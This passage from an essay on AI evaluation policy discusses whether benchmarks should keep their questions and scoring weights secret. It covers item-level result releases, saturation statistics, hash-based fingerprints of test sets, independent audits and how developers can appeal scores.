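This works for the SAT because outsiders can compare students' scores with their later college grades. A test of whether a model could help somebody spread a pathogen has no such outcomes to compare with. Its holder would need indirect evidence, such as trained biologists scoring much higher than other people. Publishing the design is still worthwhile, but it supports a dangerous-ability test less than it does the SAT.

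Truong and colleagues also include the scoring formula in the private content, because developers can optimise for a formula they know. Their example is Chatbot Arena, whose rating method is public. ISED, by contrast, asks evaluators to publish how they calculate a score and, if a model grades the replies, that model's version and instructions. For the sign-in logs, ISED's approach seems better. Knowing that a reply must name both the account and the line doesn't help a developer cheat, and outsiders need the rule to understand the score.

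### Hidden scoring and developers' incentives

The case for a secret formula is stronger when a test combines several goals. Suppose a safety test covers cyberattacks and self-harm. A developer has ten weeks to improve its model, and each week of work raises the model's score in one area by one point. If the published weights are 80% for cyberattacks and 20% for self-harm, the developer gains most by spending all ten weeks on cyberattacks, which adds 8 points to its overall score.

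Now suppose the holder announces that it will toss a coin to decide which area gets 80%. Ten weeks on one area will add either 8 points or 2, while five weeks on each will add 5 points for certain. The average is 5 points either way, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both areas.

Truong and colleagues cite an economic model of this kind by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer. In it, random weights can work better than any published ones if the person being judged dislikes risk and knows better than the judge which task they find easier. The dislike of risk matters a great deal. Suppose the developer gains 1.2 points a week on cyberattacks and still only one on self-harm. It would average 6 points by working only on cyberattacks and 5.5 by dividing its time equally. If it cared only about the average, the coin toss would not make it work on self-harm.

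Random questions can have a similar effect to random weights. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg studied people who make an effort to change themselves to get a better result from an automated classifier. They proved that the classifier needs some randomness to best balance accuracy against that effort. Truong and colleagues compare this to a test that draws its questions from a changing hidden set, so the same model can get a different score on a second attempt.

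Other models in the same literature show drawbacks of secrecy. In one, a hidden rule becomes less accurate than a public one because its owner does not know what people believe about it. In another, people work out parts of a hidden rule by comparing their results, which gives some groups an advantage over others. AI developers could work out parts of a secret test by comparing their scores in the same way.

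All these results depend on how developers respond. Secrecy helps if they would use the published rule to raise their scores without improving their models, but if they would use it to make their models safer, hiding it loses those improvements. The results also depend on the holder being honest, because a holder that chooses the weights in secret can choose ones that suit a favoured developer. It would be safer for the holder to commit to the weights before the test and reveal them afterwards. Nobody has checked this theory against how AI developers behave, so it is a reason to try hidden weights rather than evidence that they work.

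### Results for each case

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* takes the opposite view and argues for publishing as much as possible about every question and reply. To show that this is practical, it introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

Such data can help find bad questions. For each question, the researchers calculate the correlation between whether a model gets it right and the model's score on the other questions. This is normally positive, because stronger models are more likely to get a given question right. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, while others were close to zero or negative.

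Suppose six models score 80%, 75%, 70%, 55%, 50% and 45% on the other sign-in logs, but on log 17 the three strongest are marked wrong and the three weakest right. The correlation between the models' scores on the other logs and their results on log 17 is about −0.95, so somebody should check the answer to log 17. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), by the Stanford team, uses patterns in models' replies in this way to choose questions for experts to review.

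Results on individual test cases can also show what a test measures. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main differences between models seemed to depend on the kind of reasoning a question required rather than its subject. One group of questions required multi-step calculations, and another mostly required recall. This supports the MMLU-Pro paper's claim that the test demands more reasoning, though a language model suggested the labels for these groups and people then revised them.

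These methods have limits with AI models. Many models share training data or descend from one another, so 70 models provide less independent evidence than 70 students. A negative correlation can also mean that a question tests a different skill from the rest, so an expert still has to read the question.

Publishing questions and replies risks contaminating training data. The researchers respond that developers could use the released questions to filter their data, and outsiders could check whether they had. This helps only with developers that want to filter. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well safeguards such as embargoes would work in practice.

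A trustee could publish the results without the questions, as a table of ones and zeros with a row for each model and a column for each case. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* contains such a table for 71 models and 13,868 questions. Without seeing the questions, outsiders could use the trustee's table to find a case that looks suspicious and report its number to the trustee.

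Even this table can leak answers. A developer that had kept the prompts and its model's replies could look up which replies were right. On a yes-or-no test, it would then know every answer. The trustee should therefore publish the table only after it retires the cases, and let approved researchers use it before then.

### Whether secret tests last longer

Some evidence seems to suggest that secrecy achieves little. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. The researchers started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, added widely cited ones, and kept those with clear rules and enough recent scores. They then filled some gaps, such as in languages other than English, and ended up with 60 text benchmarks.

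For each benchmark, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. With n questions, they estimated the standard error of the difference as

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

and calculated a saturation index:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart, and near 0 when they are far apart. On a test with 1,000 questions and scores of 92% and 90%, it is about 0.93, which counts as very high.

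Nearly half the benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, and privacy also had no reliable effect in a statistical model that accounted for age, size and other features.

The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose public benchmarks saturate half the time and private ones only a quarter of the time. There would be a 26% chance that at least two of the four private ones were saturated, which would make them look no better than the public ones. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

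The index also depends on an unusual standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced n, the number of questions, with √n so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats 1,000 questions as if they were about 32. With the usual formula, the index in the example would be 0.09 instead of 0.93. Switching formulas left the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore less secure than the finding that older benchmarks are more saturated.

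More fundamentally, secrecy is meant to make scores trustworthy, and saturation does not measure that. Suppose the five best models can truly solve 99% of school arithmetic problems. They will saturate a secret test as surely as a public one, but only the secret test gives good evidence that they did not memorise the answers. Akhtar and colleagues write that saturation can mean models have mastered a task, and they recommend rotating hidden sets of questions. Their results are a good reason not to expect a secret test to stay difficult for longer, but they provide little evidence about whether its scores are more trustworthy.

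### Published fingerprints

A trustee can prove that it has not altered a test by publishing a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from all the cases. This extends the hash that an author receives when depositing a case:

1. The trustee adds a long random string to each case, with its answer and scoring rule, and computes the hash.
2. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left.
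3. Before the first run, it publishes this last hash and the number of cases in a dated public record that it cannot edit.

If somebody later questions case 17, the trustee can show a reviewer the case, its random string and a few of the other hashes (at most seven for a set of 100 cases). The reviewer recalculates the last hash and compares it with the published one. A match shows that case 17 was in the set on that date in exactly this form, and the other 99 cases stay hidden.

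The trustee therefore can't change an answer or drop an inconvenient case after seeing the results. The fingerprint can also include the category weights, which would make it safer to keep them hidden. If the trustee has to correct a mistake, it should publish a new fingerprint and state how many cases changed and why.

A fingerprint does not show that the answers are right or that the original choice of cases was fair. In the earlier example, the holder could have tried both models on all 120 cases before publishing anything. To prevent a biased choice, it could publish a fingerprint of all 120 and then select the final 100 by a random draw it doesn't control. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the score follows from the fingerprinted answers.

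### Sample cases and an independent audit

Published samples are most useful if the trustee picks them at random from the same collection as the secret cases. If outsiders find five wrong answers in the university group's 100 published logs, the secret logs probably have a similar error rate, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. Samples the group chose by hand would show only what it wanted people to see. The invented examples that ISED suggests for dangerous subjects can explain the format but provide no evidence about errors in the real questions.

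An auditor therefore also needs to read some secret cases, and can use models' replies to decide which ones. Suppose 60 of a library's 1,200 answers are wrong, and Yue and Vance's method works as well as it did on MMLU. It would flag about 26 cases, of which about 24 would have wrong answers. Reading 26 cases at random would find only one or two. Correcting the flagged cases would still leave 36 wrong answers, so the auditor should read a random sample as well. The public report can give the number of cases read, the number of mistakes and their general type without quoting any questions.

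### Funding, access and appeals

ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. For a shared library, this disclosure should state who paid for the cases, who owns them, who can block publication of a result, and which developers have seen any questions or answers. The library should publish it before the first score to avoid repeating what happened with FrontierMath, whose contributors learned of OpenAI's access only after OpenAI had announced its result. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers see which scores to treat with more caution.

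Developers need a way to appeal because a wrong answer key can cost them sales or bring extra scrutiny. A developer in a double-blind test cannot identify a particular mistake but can base an appeal on a suspicious pattern in its scores. Suppose its model gets 80 of the 100 published logs right and 60 of the 100 secret ones, a gap of about 3.2 standard errors. The model may have trained on the published logs, or the secret ones may contain mistakes. An independent panel, like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, could check the secret logs for mistakes.

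The trustee should count each appeal against the developer's query budget, because a corrected score reveals something about the answers. It should also apply any correction to every model that took the test. Otherwise the companies with the most staff to write appeals would gain the most.
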